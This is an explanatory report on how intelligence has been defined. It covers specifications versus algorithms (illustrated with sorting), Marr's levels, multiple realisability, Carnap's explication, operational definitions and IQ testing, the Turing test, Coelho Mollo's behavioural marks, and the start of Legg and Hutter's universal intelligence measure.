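# Defining Intelligence: Formal Measures, Essence Claims and Algorithms

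## Three questions inside "What is intelligence?"

Intelligence is the ability, or bundle of abilities, that people attribute to someone who learns fast, reasons well and copes with unfamiliar problems. Psychologists test for it in people, biologists look for it in octopuses and other animals, and computer scientists try to build it into machines. These groups do not share a definition, and a dictionary is not much help. According to the Cambridge Dictionary, intelligent people are good at understanding and learning, and they use reason to reach their judgments and opinions. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that "understand" is about as unclear as "intelligence", and that learning well may mean different things for a person and an AI system.

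People who ask what intelligence is are often asking different things. Some want a standard for judging whether one system is more intelligent than another. One possible standard is that a system is more intelligent the better it achieves its goals across many environments. This is a specification, meaning a statement of what a system must do to count as intelligent, or as more intelligent, that leaves open how the system does it.

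Others want to know what makes a system intelligent. One answer is "It is intelligent because it can predict what will happen and benefit from its predictions." This is an essence claim, a claim that a certain property makes a thing intelligent in every case and explains why it is intelligent.

Some people who ask the question want to know how a system produces intelligence. "The brain produces intelligence by adjusting the connections between its neurons until its predictions improve" is an algorithmic claim. Advice to build machines that work the same way is an algorithmic prescription, and it could be good advice even if brains turned out not to work that way.

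The same sentence can answer any of these questions. "Intelligence is prediction" might mean that researchers should rank systems by how well they predict, that intelligence consists in prediction, or that brains run a prediction algorithm. Evidence for one reading may not support the others. For example, a brain scan could refute the claim about brains without making the ranking less useful.

### Sorting: one specification, two algorithms

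Sorting a list of numbers is a simple example of the difference between a specification and an algorithm. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on proving programs correct, specifies that the output must be in ascending order and must be a permutation of the input (the same items, each as many times as before). The second condition is needed because an empty list counts as being in order, so a program that always returned an empty list would meet the first.

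Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. According to Princeton's *Elementary Sorts*, people often sort bridge hands this way. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Both meet the specification, and their outputs are identical for a list of numbers.

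Insertion sort makes far more comparisons than merge sort on a long, randomly ordered list. Princeton's *Analysis of Algorithms* counts them. When insertion sort picks up an item with $i$ others already in place, it compares the item with about half of them on average. Over a randomly ordered list of $N$ items, this adds up to about $N^2/4$ comparisons, or $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ for a million items. Merge sort halves a million-item list about 20 times to get down to single items, and each round of merging takes at most a million comparisons, so it needs about $2 \times 10^7$. At $10^8$ comparisons a second, the speed that Princeton lecture slides assume for a home computer, insertion sort would take roughly 42 minutes and merge sort a fifth of a second.

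A specification does not determine the algorithm. Someone who knows only that a program sorts a list cannot tell which method it uses. Reading only the code for insertion sort might also leave them unaware that other methods exist. A stricter specification rules out some algorithms. A limit of a billion comparisons for a million random items would exclude insertion sort, and a ban on making a second copy of the list would exclude ordinary merge sort. But shellsort, a faster relative of insertion sort, would meet both requirements, and other algorithms probably would too.

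The analogy has an important limit, because everyone agrees what sorting is. *Insertion Sort* gives three equivalent definitions of "in order" in formal logic, and the only reason to prefer one is that it makes the proofs easier. Definitions of intelligence are not equivalent, since a ranking by IQ score and a ranking by success at earning rewards can put the same two systems in opposite orders. Course material from Princeton raises the general question of how anyone could prove that a specification is the right one, even if a programmer can prove that a program satisfies it. Although this is not a worry for sorting, it is most of the difficulty in defining intelligence. No one doubts that a program that always returns lists in order is really sorting them, but plenty of people would grant that a machine meets some standard of performance and still deny that it is intelligent.

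### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr turned this kind of separation into a method for studying vision. He explains the method using the example of a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), the opening chapter of his book *Vision*.

The top level is what the machine computes and why. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Those four constraints define addition, whatever the machine is made of. The middle level is a representation and an algorithm, for instance Arabic numerals and the schoolroom rule of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil and an electronic till may run the same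 algorithm, and two of Marr's contemporaries built a computer that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. There need not be exactly three levels (Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four), and the levels have nothing to do with size. As Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out, a whole sits at a higher level of organisation than its parts, but that is a different use of the word "level".

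Marr held that the levels are coupled "only loosely", and his work on stereo vision, the way the brain matches the images from the two eyes, illustrates this. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for the matching in 1976, but experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use it. In 1979 they proposed another, which fitted the evidence better. An algorithmic claim should be replaced in this way when it fails a test, and replacing this one did not change the specification above it, the account of what the brain has to compute.

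He also thought that early AI research had suffered from ignoring the distinction. He complained that researchers had for too long treated a program that performed a task as a theory of the task. His remedy was to start at the top. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, with no aerodynamics.

It is less clear how to follow that advice for intelligence as a whole. Marr's top level requires a task and a reason why a particular computation is the right one for it. In the shopping example, four constraints uniquely determine addition, but nobody has an equally uncontroversial list for intelligence. Marr's scheme also has no separate place for an essence claim. It classifies explanations of how a system does a job, and leaves open whether doing that job amounts to being intelligent.

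### One property, many mechanisms

The cash register and the child raise the question of whether different mechanisms in different systems can produce the same property, which philosophers call multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the debate to Hilary Putnam, who in 1967 used pain to attack the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses seem able to feel pain. If pain were one kind of brain state, all of these animals would have to share it, despite their very different nervous systems, and so would any robot or Martian that could possibly be in pain. Putnam thought this almost certainly false.

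Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 from psychology to the other "special sciences", such as economics. Even if every event these sciences describe is a physical event, the physical events that fall under one psychological term may have so little in common that physics has no single word for them, only a long list joined by "or". Such a list is unlikely to form a law of nature. Much of the intuition behind such arguments came from computing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of a "copy" command, which runs on many kinds of hardware even though no single physical process occurs in all of them.

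David Lewis replied to Putnam that pain might be identical to one physical state in people and to another in molluscs. He compared this to the statement "There is only one winning lottery number", which is consistent with this week's number being 03 and last week's 61 once the speaker adds "per week". Later writers added the example of temperature, which is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something else in a plasma, and which even a vacuum can have, though it contains no molecules. Physicists still count the reduction of temperature to microphysics as a success, though for one kind of matter at a time. Jaegwon Kim defended "local reductions" of psychology on this model. He and John Bickle also questioned how much variety there is across species, since neuroscientists routinely assume that neural mechanisms carry over from one species to another.

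Lewis's version seems the most useful for intelligence. A discovery about how human brains solve problems could be correct but hold only for brains like ours. Extending it to every intelligent system requires a further argument that no other mechanism would work, and the sorting example suggests how hard that argument is to make. In 1988 Putnam went beyond differences in hardware, arguing that systems in different *computational* states can also share a mental property. He used this against functionalism, the theory of mind that his original argument had helped to establish.

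### Carnap's explication

If there is no agreed specification, one way to choose one is a procedure the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. He set it out most fully in 1950, while trying to make sense of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes explication as replacing a vague concept (the explicandum) with a more exact one (the explicatum). The first step is to clarify, using examples, which use of the old word is at stake.

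Carnap judged a replacement concept by four criteria, all of them matters of degree. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most cases. It should be exact, with clear rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, which mostly means useful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other three criteria allow. These criteria can conflict. Everyday speech once counted whales as fish, but biologists accepted a less similar concept that excluded whales because it was more fruitful. Chen, who applies the criteria to intelligence, gives an example of a definition with too little similarity, in which intelligence is the time a person takes to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and simple, but it is useless because it is too far from what anyone meant by intelligence.

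On this view no explicatum is the correct one, but some are more satisfactory than others, and several can coexist for different purposes. Carnap also found that some of the people arguing over the definition of "probability" were talking about different things. Some meant the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and others meant the long-run frequency of an event. People arguing over the definition of "intelligence" may also be talking about different things.

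Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject without solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing of value is lost when they disappear. For intelligence, Carnap seems to be right about comparisons, since someone who needs to compare two systems loses little by replacing the everyday word with an exact measure. But Strawson seems to be right about the question of what in a brain lets its owner solve new problems, because vague language did not create that question and no choice of measure will answer it.

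### Relative to a model, and still objective

A specification of intelligence usually depends on a set-up that includes the systems being compared, their environments and goals, the weight given to each environment, and sometimes the observer. This report calls a result "model-relative" if it holds only given such a set-up. Here "model" means the formal assumptions, not a trained neural network.

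Velocity has the same character. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are matters of fact, though neither is the velocity she has "in herself". Once the frame of reference is fixed, an observer who gets 25 relative to the track has made a mistake, which a better measurement will reveal. By contrast, two passengers can disagree about whether the journey is pleasant without either being wrong. People choose the frame, but they can choose it well or badly. A timetable, for example, needs speeds relative to the track.

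Carnap's account of evidence works this way too. In one of his two senses of confirmation, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability *relative to a probability measure* $P$. Two people with different measures may get different answers, but once they agree on $P$, they can calculate whether the evidence confirms the hypothesis.

Even which sorting algorithm is more efficient on average depends on a model of how often different kinds of list occur. If the million items arrive in random order, insertion sort makes about 12,500 times as many comparisons as merge sort. If they arrive already in order, insertion sort makes a single pass of 999,999 comparisons, fewer than ordinary merge sort makes.

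Intelligence scores are harder to convert than velocities. Adding a passenger's velocity relative to the carriage to the carriage's velocity relative to the track gives the passenger's velocity relative to the track. But calculating what a system would have scored with different weights on the environments requires its results in each environment, not just its original overall score.

### Starting with an imprecise definition

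The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argues that research can start without an exact specification of intelligence. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* begins with AI researchers who, when asked about "human-level" AI, replied that the term was not well defined. The essay accepts the complaint but holds that discussion can continue anyway. Precision tends to come late in a field's development. Mathematicians used numbers for millennia before set theory gave them a proper definition in the twentieth century.

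Self-driving cars are the more telling example, because engineers made progress on them without a definition that settled which cars counted. The unsettled cases included a car that followed a buried cable, the 1995 Navlab car that drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States, and the cars that finished a 132-mile desert course in 2005 with only GPS coordinates for the route.

They did have precise measures of other things, as MIRI notes: accident rates, speed, and the share of the time a car could run unassisted. This limits what the example proves. The vague headline term did no harm because people could use accident figures to decide whether one car was better than another. With intelligence, the comparison often depends on the headline term itself, so vagueness does more harm. The mathematicians' example is limited in a similar way, since they agreed on their sums long before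 they agreed on what a number is.

MIRI's working definition starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled this formula from many earlier definitions in 2007, and it underlies their formal measure, universal intelligence. MIRI likes it because it concerns performance that an outsider can measure, whatever produces that performance, and because it can cover insects and computers as well as people. But if two agents do equally well and one needs far more resources, the other seems more intelligent, so MIRI divides the ability to achieve goals by the resources used. MIRI admits that this is still vague. Making it exact would require settling which goals and environments to include and how heavily to weight each. MIRI suggests weighting them by human concerns, since success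 in our solar system matters more to us than success inside a black hole.

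## Defining intelligence by tests and observed behaviour

Because engineers had accident rates, they could compare self-driving cars without defining them. Many psychologists have wanted an equally firm measure of intelligence, and one way to get it is through an operational definition, which gives a test or measurement procedure for deciding when a term applies. Green (1992) wrote in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* that psychologists treat the need for such definitions almost as a matter of faith. In his example, a researcher who cannot directly measure anger instead measures how loudly people speak, or their blood pressure, and takes that as the operational definition of anger.

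### Bridgman's operations

The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the idea its best-known statement in 1927. He studied matter at pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, where every existing gauge broke down. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the philosopher Hasok Chang finds it unsurprising that someone with this experience worried about concepts nobody could measure. Einstein's work worried Bridgman too. Einstein had noticed that judging whether two events happen at the same time takes a different procedure when they are far apart than when they are in the same place. Earlier physicists had missed this because they used one word for both cases.

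Bridgman concluded that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" by which people measure it. His main example was length. A surveyor measures a football pitch by laying down a ruler, while an astronomer measures the distance to the moon by timing light there and back. Bridgman held that these are, strictly speaking, two concepts and should have two names. He accepted the single word "length" as a convenience if both procedures gave the same number wherever both could be used.

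### Boring's formula

The psychologist Edwin Boring had reached a similar view of intelligence four years earlier. The results of the US Army's tests of recruits during the First World War had started a public quarrel. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) complained that numerical scores made an intelligence test look like a foot rule or a pair of scales. He argued that people know how to isolate length and weight, in soldiers or in bricks, but that an intelligence test is a different sort of measure.

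In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Boring started from what testers had observed. People differ widely in their scores and cannot change them much, even when they try hard. A second test puts the same people in roughly the same order. Children improve until they are about 14 on average, but they tend to keep their rank among other children. Boring argued that these findings give psychologists something they can measure, and that psychologists should begin by using "intelligence" to mean only a person's ability to score well on such tests. He summarized this as "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called the definition narrow and offered it as a starting point for psychologists to keep until observation allowed them to extend it. He would have preferred a technical term because the everyday word means much more.

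The everyday meaning of intelligence had already caused public alarm when army psychologists put the average "mental age" of American adults at about 14. Boring answered that intelligence as the tests measure it stops growing at about that age, much as height stops at about 20, while skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adulthood. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, but nobody doubted their value to the army.

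Boring did not keep to his own formula, though. He noticed that the parts of a test, such as arithmetic and verbal relations, correlate only moderately. He explained this by supposing that each part depends partly on intelligence, a "common factor", and partly on some special ability. He then said that no test measures pure intelligence. That remark makes sense if "what the tests test" means whatever lies behind good performance on all of them, but not if it means the performance itself. The formula can be read either way, and much of the later argument about it depends on which reading is right.

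### The trouble with letting the test decide

If a concept's meaning is the procedure used to measure it, two IQ tests with different questions measure two different properties. A psychologist who replaced a badly worded question would not be measuring intelligence any better, because she would be measuring something else. A test could not be mistaken either, because, as the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out, a method of measurement that defines its own concept is automatically valid. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that this would produce too many concepts. Scientists try to explain a great deal with a few concepts, but under Bridgman's rule every new thermometer would add a new kind of temperature.

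Bridgman accepted some of this. He thought scientists should show that two procedures measure the same thing before assuming so, which is sensible advice for anyone comparing IQ tests. But he admitted in 1938 that calling a concept "synonymous" with its operations had gone too far. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, in a passage on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* page, wrote that nobody could take the claim literally.

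The harder problem is error, and Chang has a good example of how people detect it. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the heat of kilns in which mercury boiled and glass melted. He noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures and based a scale on the shrinkage. On a strict operationalist view, his scale could not be wrong about the quantity it defined. But when Wedgwood converted his results to Fahrenheit, he got 21,877 degrees for one furnace, and the chemist John Frederic Daniell did not believe numbers like these. Every chemist knew that silver melts soon after it turns bright red, so its melting point could hardly be four and a half times as high as red heat, as Wedgwood's scale implied. Daniell's argument relied on everyday experience with fires and crucibles, not on an advanced theory of heat.

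Chang argues that measurement is only one use of a concept, so the other uses can show that a measure is bad. The same is true of intelligence. If good mathematicians and engineers regularly scored near the bottom on a new IQ test, people would doubt the test.

### Definitions as tools

Uljana Feest, a philosopher of science who first trained as a psychologist, doubts that many psychologists ever believed the extreme view. She explained her own reading to Sutton (2025), in *‘Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart’*. Researchers noticed that people who did badly on ordinary memory tests could still do well on "priming" tests, which show the effect of an earlier experience without asking anyone to recall it. They suspected a separate kind of memory, called it implicit memory, and provisionally identified it by the priming tests. This let them study something they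 did not yet understand, and they could change the definition and devise other tests as they learned more.

On this reading, an operational definition is a first guess about what to observe. For example, Edward Tolman treated hunger in his rat experiments as the time since the last feeding. That is workable, but Cronbach and Meehl (1955) pointed out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that if hunger is the body's need for food, it also depends on how much energy the animal has used, so a rat that has run all day would be hungrier than one that has slept.

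Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how to assess it when there is no accepted standard to check the test against. They said a researcher has to set out a network of expected connections between the property, other properties and things people can observe. If the test measures the property, its scores should fit the network.

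They imagined a researcher building an intelligence test out of seven tasks: vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, spotting similarities, telling apart two nearby touches on the skin, reaction time, and finding the middle of a line. Results on the first four correlate, while the other three have little to do with them or with each other, so the researcher decides that intelligence is skill with words. At first this seems right, because people with low scores express themselves badly and misread complicated instructions. Then a task with blocks, explained entirely in mime, proves to be strongly related to the same four tasks. The researcher now has to reconsider what the test measures, which someone who had defined intelligence as the score on the original test would have had no reason to do.

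People can also come to trust a test more than the judgments that first supported it. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its results tended to agree with schoolteachers' opinions. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would trust the score and ask what was distorting the child's schoolwork or the teachers' opinion. They compared this to the thermometer, which people once checked against their sense of touch and now use to correct it. The comparison seems too favourable to IQ tests. People trust thermometers partly because kinetic theory explains why mercury expands when heated, and psychologists had no equally good explanation of a high IQ.

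Validity comes in degrees, and Cronbach and Meehl showed how to put rough bounds on it. Suppose that a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetical knowledge, and that creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, squaring gives a tentative minimum of 36%. The share that reflects creativity then lies between 36% and 84%. (Boring had read a correlation of 60% as meaning 60% intelligence, which is too generous by this reckoning.)

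Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged that validating a test persuades only people who accept roughly the same theory of the property being tested. If one psychologist means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince only one of them that a test measures it. Validity therefore depends on a theory of the property. But once researchers agree on a theory, their results can still count against the test.

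### A serious defence of Boring

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) write in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that Boring's definition might be right, though they note that psychology students learn early on that it is silly.

Their argument starts from a well-established finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. The traditional explanation is a common cause, which psychologists call *g*, for general intelligence. If *g* exists, a tester can measure it with any suitable set of tasks, and adding more good tasks improves the measurement. In 2006, van der Maas and others proposed another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities such as memory, spatial skill and language help one another develop. A child with a good memory picks up words faster, and knowing more words may make it easier to remember things.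 After some years the abilities would all correlate, even without a common cause.

If that is how the correlations arise, an IQ score is an index, like the Dow Jones average, which summarises the share prices of certain companies but does not make the economy grow. Looking for the gene or brain area responsible for *g* would then be fruitless, although particular components of intelligence, such as working memory, could still correspond to identifiable processes in the brain.

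On this view, the consequences meant to refute Boring's formula are true. Two tests made of different tasks do produce two different indexes, and neither is closer to a person's real intelligence. One test can still be better than another for a purpose such as predicting success at school or work. Van der Maas and colleagues add that a society that came to value computational thinking more could reasonably give it more weight in the index. The index might even include the number of books a person owns.

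This argument depends on mutualism being correct, as they say themselves. They report that mutualism accounts for the main findings of intelligence research, but a common cause would also explain why the tests correlate. They have shown that the choice between the two readings of Boring's formula is partly empirical. If there is a common cause, "what the tests test" is that cause, and a test can measure it badly; otherwise, tested intelligence can only be the score.

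Either way, the formula is about people, because the correlations come from testing people. Boring recognised this and would not count learning a maze or opening a puzzle-box as a test of an animal's intelligence until someone had shown that it correlated with the common factor. It is hard to see how anyone could show that for an octopus or a computer.

### Turing's replacement question

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing called it absurd to settle this by studying how people ordinarily use the words, since the answer would then depend on an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a closely related one about a game. In what people now call the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if the judge often gets it wrong.

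Turing replaces an unclear question with a clearer one, which resembles Carnap's explication. Many people have nonetheless treated the test as a definition of intelligence. One problem with this definition is that passing the test does not seem necessary for intelligence. An octopus cannot type, and a brilliant person who knows no English will fail a test in English. A machine that instantly multiplied ten-digit numbers would reveal that it was a machine unless it hid the ability.

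Whether passing is sufficient is more disputed. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, agree with Turing that people should judge a system from the outside, by how it responds to inputs. But they argue that he was wrong to infer intelligence from great skill in conversation. A chess engine can be superb at chess and do nothing else. They thought language models such as ChatGPT had shown a similar skill with language, which made the models "somewhat" intelligent. They propose a combination of learning, knowledge and reasoning instead. This may not keep to judging a system from the outside, because they define reasoning in terms of its internal model of the world.

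A defender of Turing could reply that conversation is unlike chess because the judge can bring up anything, including chess. This is a good reply if the judge uses that freedom. A machine might fool a trusting judge for five minutes but fail against an expert who has an afternoon, so whether it passes depends on the judge and the time allowed as well as on the machine. Some people would not accept even a perfect performance as evidence of intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table, and he thought it obvious that the machine would not be intelligent.

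### Coelho Mollo's four marks

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022) tries to keep what is attractive about behavioural tests without using human beings as the standard. He first lists five requirements that a concept of intelligence would have to meet to serve psychologists, biologists and AI researchers.

- **Species-neutrality.** The concept should not favour one species in advance. Tests of language, chess or logic tend to favour ours.
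- **Origin-neutrality.** It should not favour systems that evolved over systems that someone designed, or the reverse.
- **Multiple realisability.** It should not assume that only one kind of mechanism can produce intelligence. Coelho Mollo would give this up if researchers discovered that there is only one.
- **Epistemic distinctiveness.** It should help scientists to explain or classify something that "cognition" and "rationality" do not already cover.
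- **Responsiveness to scientific practice.** It should refine the way scientists already use the word, without simply adding up their conflicting definitions.

A description of behaviour suits the first three because it leaves open what a system is made of and where it came from. For the fifth, he reviewed existing definitions and found more agreement than people usually notice, since most mention at least one of the same four features. He restates these as features of behaviour, and counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour shows them "often enough".

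- *general*, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- *flexible*, meaning that it changes appropriately when circumstances are new, changed or uncertain;
- *goal-directed*, meaning appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- *adaptive*, meaning that it changes appropriately in the light of the system's past dealings with the world.

Coelho Mollo does not offer these marks as necessary and sufficient conditions. He doubts that most interesting scientific concepts have such conditions, and he thinks intelligence is too varied and blurred at the edges to fit them. The marks are more like a doctor's list of symptoms. A person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, may display none of them and still be intelligent, and he says observers must then rely on other evidence. His answer to Block is similar. He accepts that an operational characterisation will fail in some contrived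 cases, but says this does not matter if it works for real systems and those that people might realistically build.

This makes his proposal hard to refute with a counterexample. A critic would have to show that scientists who use his concept learn less than they would with another one. That is a reasonable way to judge an explication, but it gives little help to two biologists who disagree about whether a slime mould is intelligent.

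### A thermostat, a chess program and a crow

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room gets colder than that and off when it gets warmer. Arguably it has a goal, but Sritriratanarak and Garcia say that any simple control system has one and that this takes no intelligence. The thermostat also responds to changes in temperature. But if someone leaves a window open in January, it keeps the heating on while the warmth escapes, and it will do the same the next time. A thermostat that learned when the family gets up would be slightly adaptive, though it would still do only one job. On Coelho Mollo's account, an ordinary thermostat lacks generality and adaptivity and has very little flexibility.

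A chess program is harder to classify. It pursues a win and finds good moves in positions nobody has seen before. Some programs are also adaptive, because they improve by training on their own games, but one with fixed rules may fall into the same trap every time. Coelho Mollo excludes chess programs because they behave appropriately in only one kind of task and so are not general in his sense. He considers Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, rational within chess but not intelligent.

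But much depends on how one counts circumstances. A game of chess contains an enormous variety of them if each position counts as one, but only a single circumstance if each task does. Coelho Mollo accepts that nobody can settle in advance which circumstances count as different. He leaves this to judgment in each case, guided by whether calling the system intelligent helps to explain anything.

Suppose a crow regularly finds food in fields, on beaches and in rubbish bins, works out how to lift the lid when someone fits one to a bin, hides spare food and comes back for it later, and avoids a person who once trapped it. This crow would show all four marks. Lifting one lid once would not be enough, because Coelho Mollo excludes successes that luck explains better. A careful researcher would fit a different lid and watch how the crow responded.

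### Why have a threshold?

All four marks seem to come in degrees, so one could say that nearly everything that behaves has some intelligence, with bacteria near the bottom of the scale and people much higher up. Coelho Mollo thinks philosophers and scientists who look for intelligence in bacteria, fungi and plants may prefer this liberal view. He argues instead for a vague threshold below which a system does not count as intelligent at all.

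His argument rests on the requirement of distinctiveness. Cognitive scientists already use "cognition" broadly, for perception, simple learning and automatic habits as well as for reasoning, and on some theories even bacteria have it. Once a biologist has called a bacterium cognitive, adding that it has very low intelligence tells us almost nothing more. If defenders of the liberal view introduce further distinctions to separate the bacterium from the crow, they have reintroduced the threshold under another name. He adds that the threshold does not exclude bacteria by definition, and that we have to find out by observation whether they meet it.

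This argument is persuasive about the label "intelligent", which is not much use if it applies to everything. It is less persuasive about the scale, which can be useful without a threshold. Physicists measure temperature without defining the point at which things become hot. Similarly, it would be informative to know how much more flexible a crow is than a bacterium, wherever the threshold for intelligence lay.

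### Appropriate to what?

The definitions of all four marks use the word "appropriate", but an observer cannot directly see whether something is appropriate. Coelho Mollo says that observers can judge generality, flexibility and adaptivity only by reference to the system's needs and goals, so the whole characterisation depends on knowing those goals.

Behaviour often leaves a system's goal open. A chess program playing a child might give away its queen. The move is a blunder if the program's goal is to win, but it may be excellent if the goal is a close game that keeps the child interested. An observer could ask the designer, but then she is no longer going by behaviour alone, and a crow has no designer to ask. She could instead infer the goal from what the program does. Almost any behaviour is appropriate to some goal, however, so she has to avoid choosing whichever goal makes the program's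 moves look best. Inferring the goal from some games and judging the program on others reduces this problem, though several goals may still fit all the games equally well.

IQ testers avoid the difficulty by assuming that people want to do well. Boring observed that people cannot greatly change their scores, but this applied to people who were trying to do well. A conscript who answers wrongly on purpose to stay out of the army gets a low score for behaviour that suits his goals. His behaviour could count as intelligent by Coelho Mollo's marks, but only if the observer guesses his goal.

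### McCarthy's undefined terms

If goals and understanding are hard to define in terms of behaviour, one option is to stop trying to define them that way. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, takes this option in a short note, *Defining intelligence* (McCarthy, 1983). He begins by saying that defining intelligence is not very fruitful for AI, because researchers need to identify many separate mechanisms, such as searching through possibilities, recognising patterns and learning from experience. He nevertheless describes an intelligent entity as one that is good at understanding what it observes or is told about its situation, and good at deciding what to do, given that it has goals.

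McCarthy put "understanding", "goals" and several other words in quotation marks to show that he was leaving them undefined. He defended this by pointing out that physicists do not give an operational definition of a charmed quark, one of the particles from which matter can be built. They have a theory about quarks, which is tested against experiments as a whole. McCarthy saw no reason to treat intelligence differently. His concepts explain one another, and only the whole group of them connects with behaviour. No law of nature guarantees that creatures who want to understand the world will have direct access to its basic components, so what they can test may not be elementary. Successful action may reveal understanding, but McCarthy did not equate the two.

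This is close to Cronbach and Meehl's network, and it offers an answer to Chen's complaint that "understand" is as unclear as "intelligence". A term can have a meaning without a definition if it belongs to a testable theory. Physicists can calculate what a detector should record if their theory of quarks is right, but McCarthy's two statements do not yet imply anything about what a particular program or person will do. Cronbach and Meehl would not have accepted the statements until they did.

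## Universal intelligence and its dependence on a reference machine

McCarthy left "goals" undefined and gave no way to calculate how intelligent a particular program is. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to provide an equation that would do this for any agent, whether a person, a fly or a computer. They started from the definition of intelligence that MIRI later borrowed, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part mathematically.

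### Agent, environment and reward

In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a tester cannot explain a task to a dog, or to a program that knows no language, but can reward it for doing the right thing. An environment can reward anything from winning at chess to solving a puzzle, so this one goal covers many tasks.

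The set-up also avoids having to guess what a system wants, which was a problem for Coelho Mollo's account, but only by stipulating that the system wants the reward. A crow that did not care about the reward would therefore score badly, however clever it was.

Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. Someone tosses both coins each round, and before they settle the agent guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. If the guess is right the agent keeps the coins, and otherwise it gets nothing. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so always guessing 1 earns 50 cents a round on average, while guessing at random earns about 33. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, always guessing 1 earns only 18 cents and always guessing 2 earns 81. An intelligent agent that had started with 1 would notice that heads came up more often than tails and switch to 2.

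Formally, an agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The definition does not specify how the agent chooses its actions, so a person pressing buttons can be an agent.

The timing of rewards also matters. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles it trails by 900 to 936. The usual way to compare them is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but the choice of rate can decide which agent is better. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that didn't require this choice, so they admitted only environments whose total reward over all time can never exceed 1. An environment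 that gives most of its reward early favours the quick agent, and one that gives it late favours the explorer.

The two-coins game breaks this rule because it can pay a dollar a round forever. It would comply if a right guess earned half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses 1 would then earn an expected total of 0.5. The expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is written $V_\mu^\pi$.

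### Weighting the environments

The measure covers every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Coin tossing qualifies because a program can calculate the odds, even though it cannot predict the tosses. A larger class would include environments that have no finite description, and nobody could test an agent in those. Legg and Hutter add that standard physics contains no law incomputable in this sense.

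There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight if the weights are to add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter decide which should count for more using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should say 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then gives 58.

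Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen computer. This computer, called the reference machine, must be a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given the right program). A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of random digits almost certainly has high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit program has 1/2,048.

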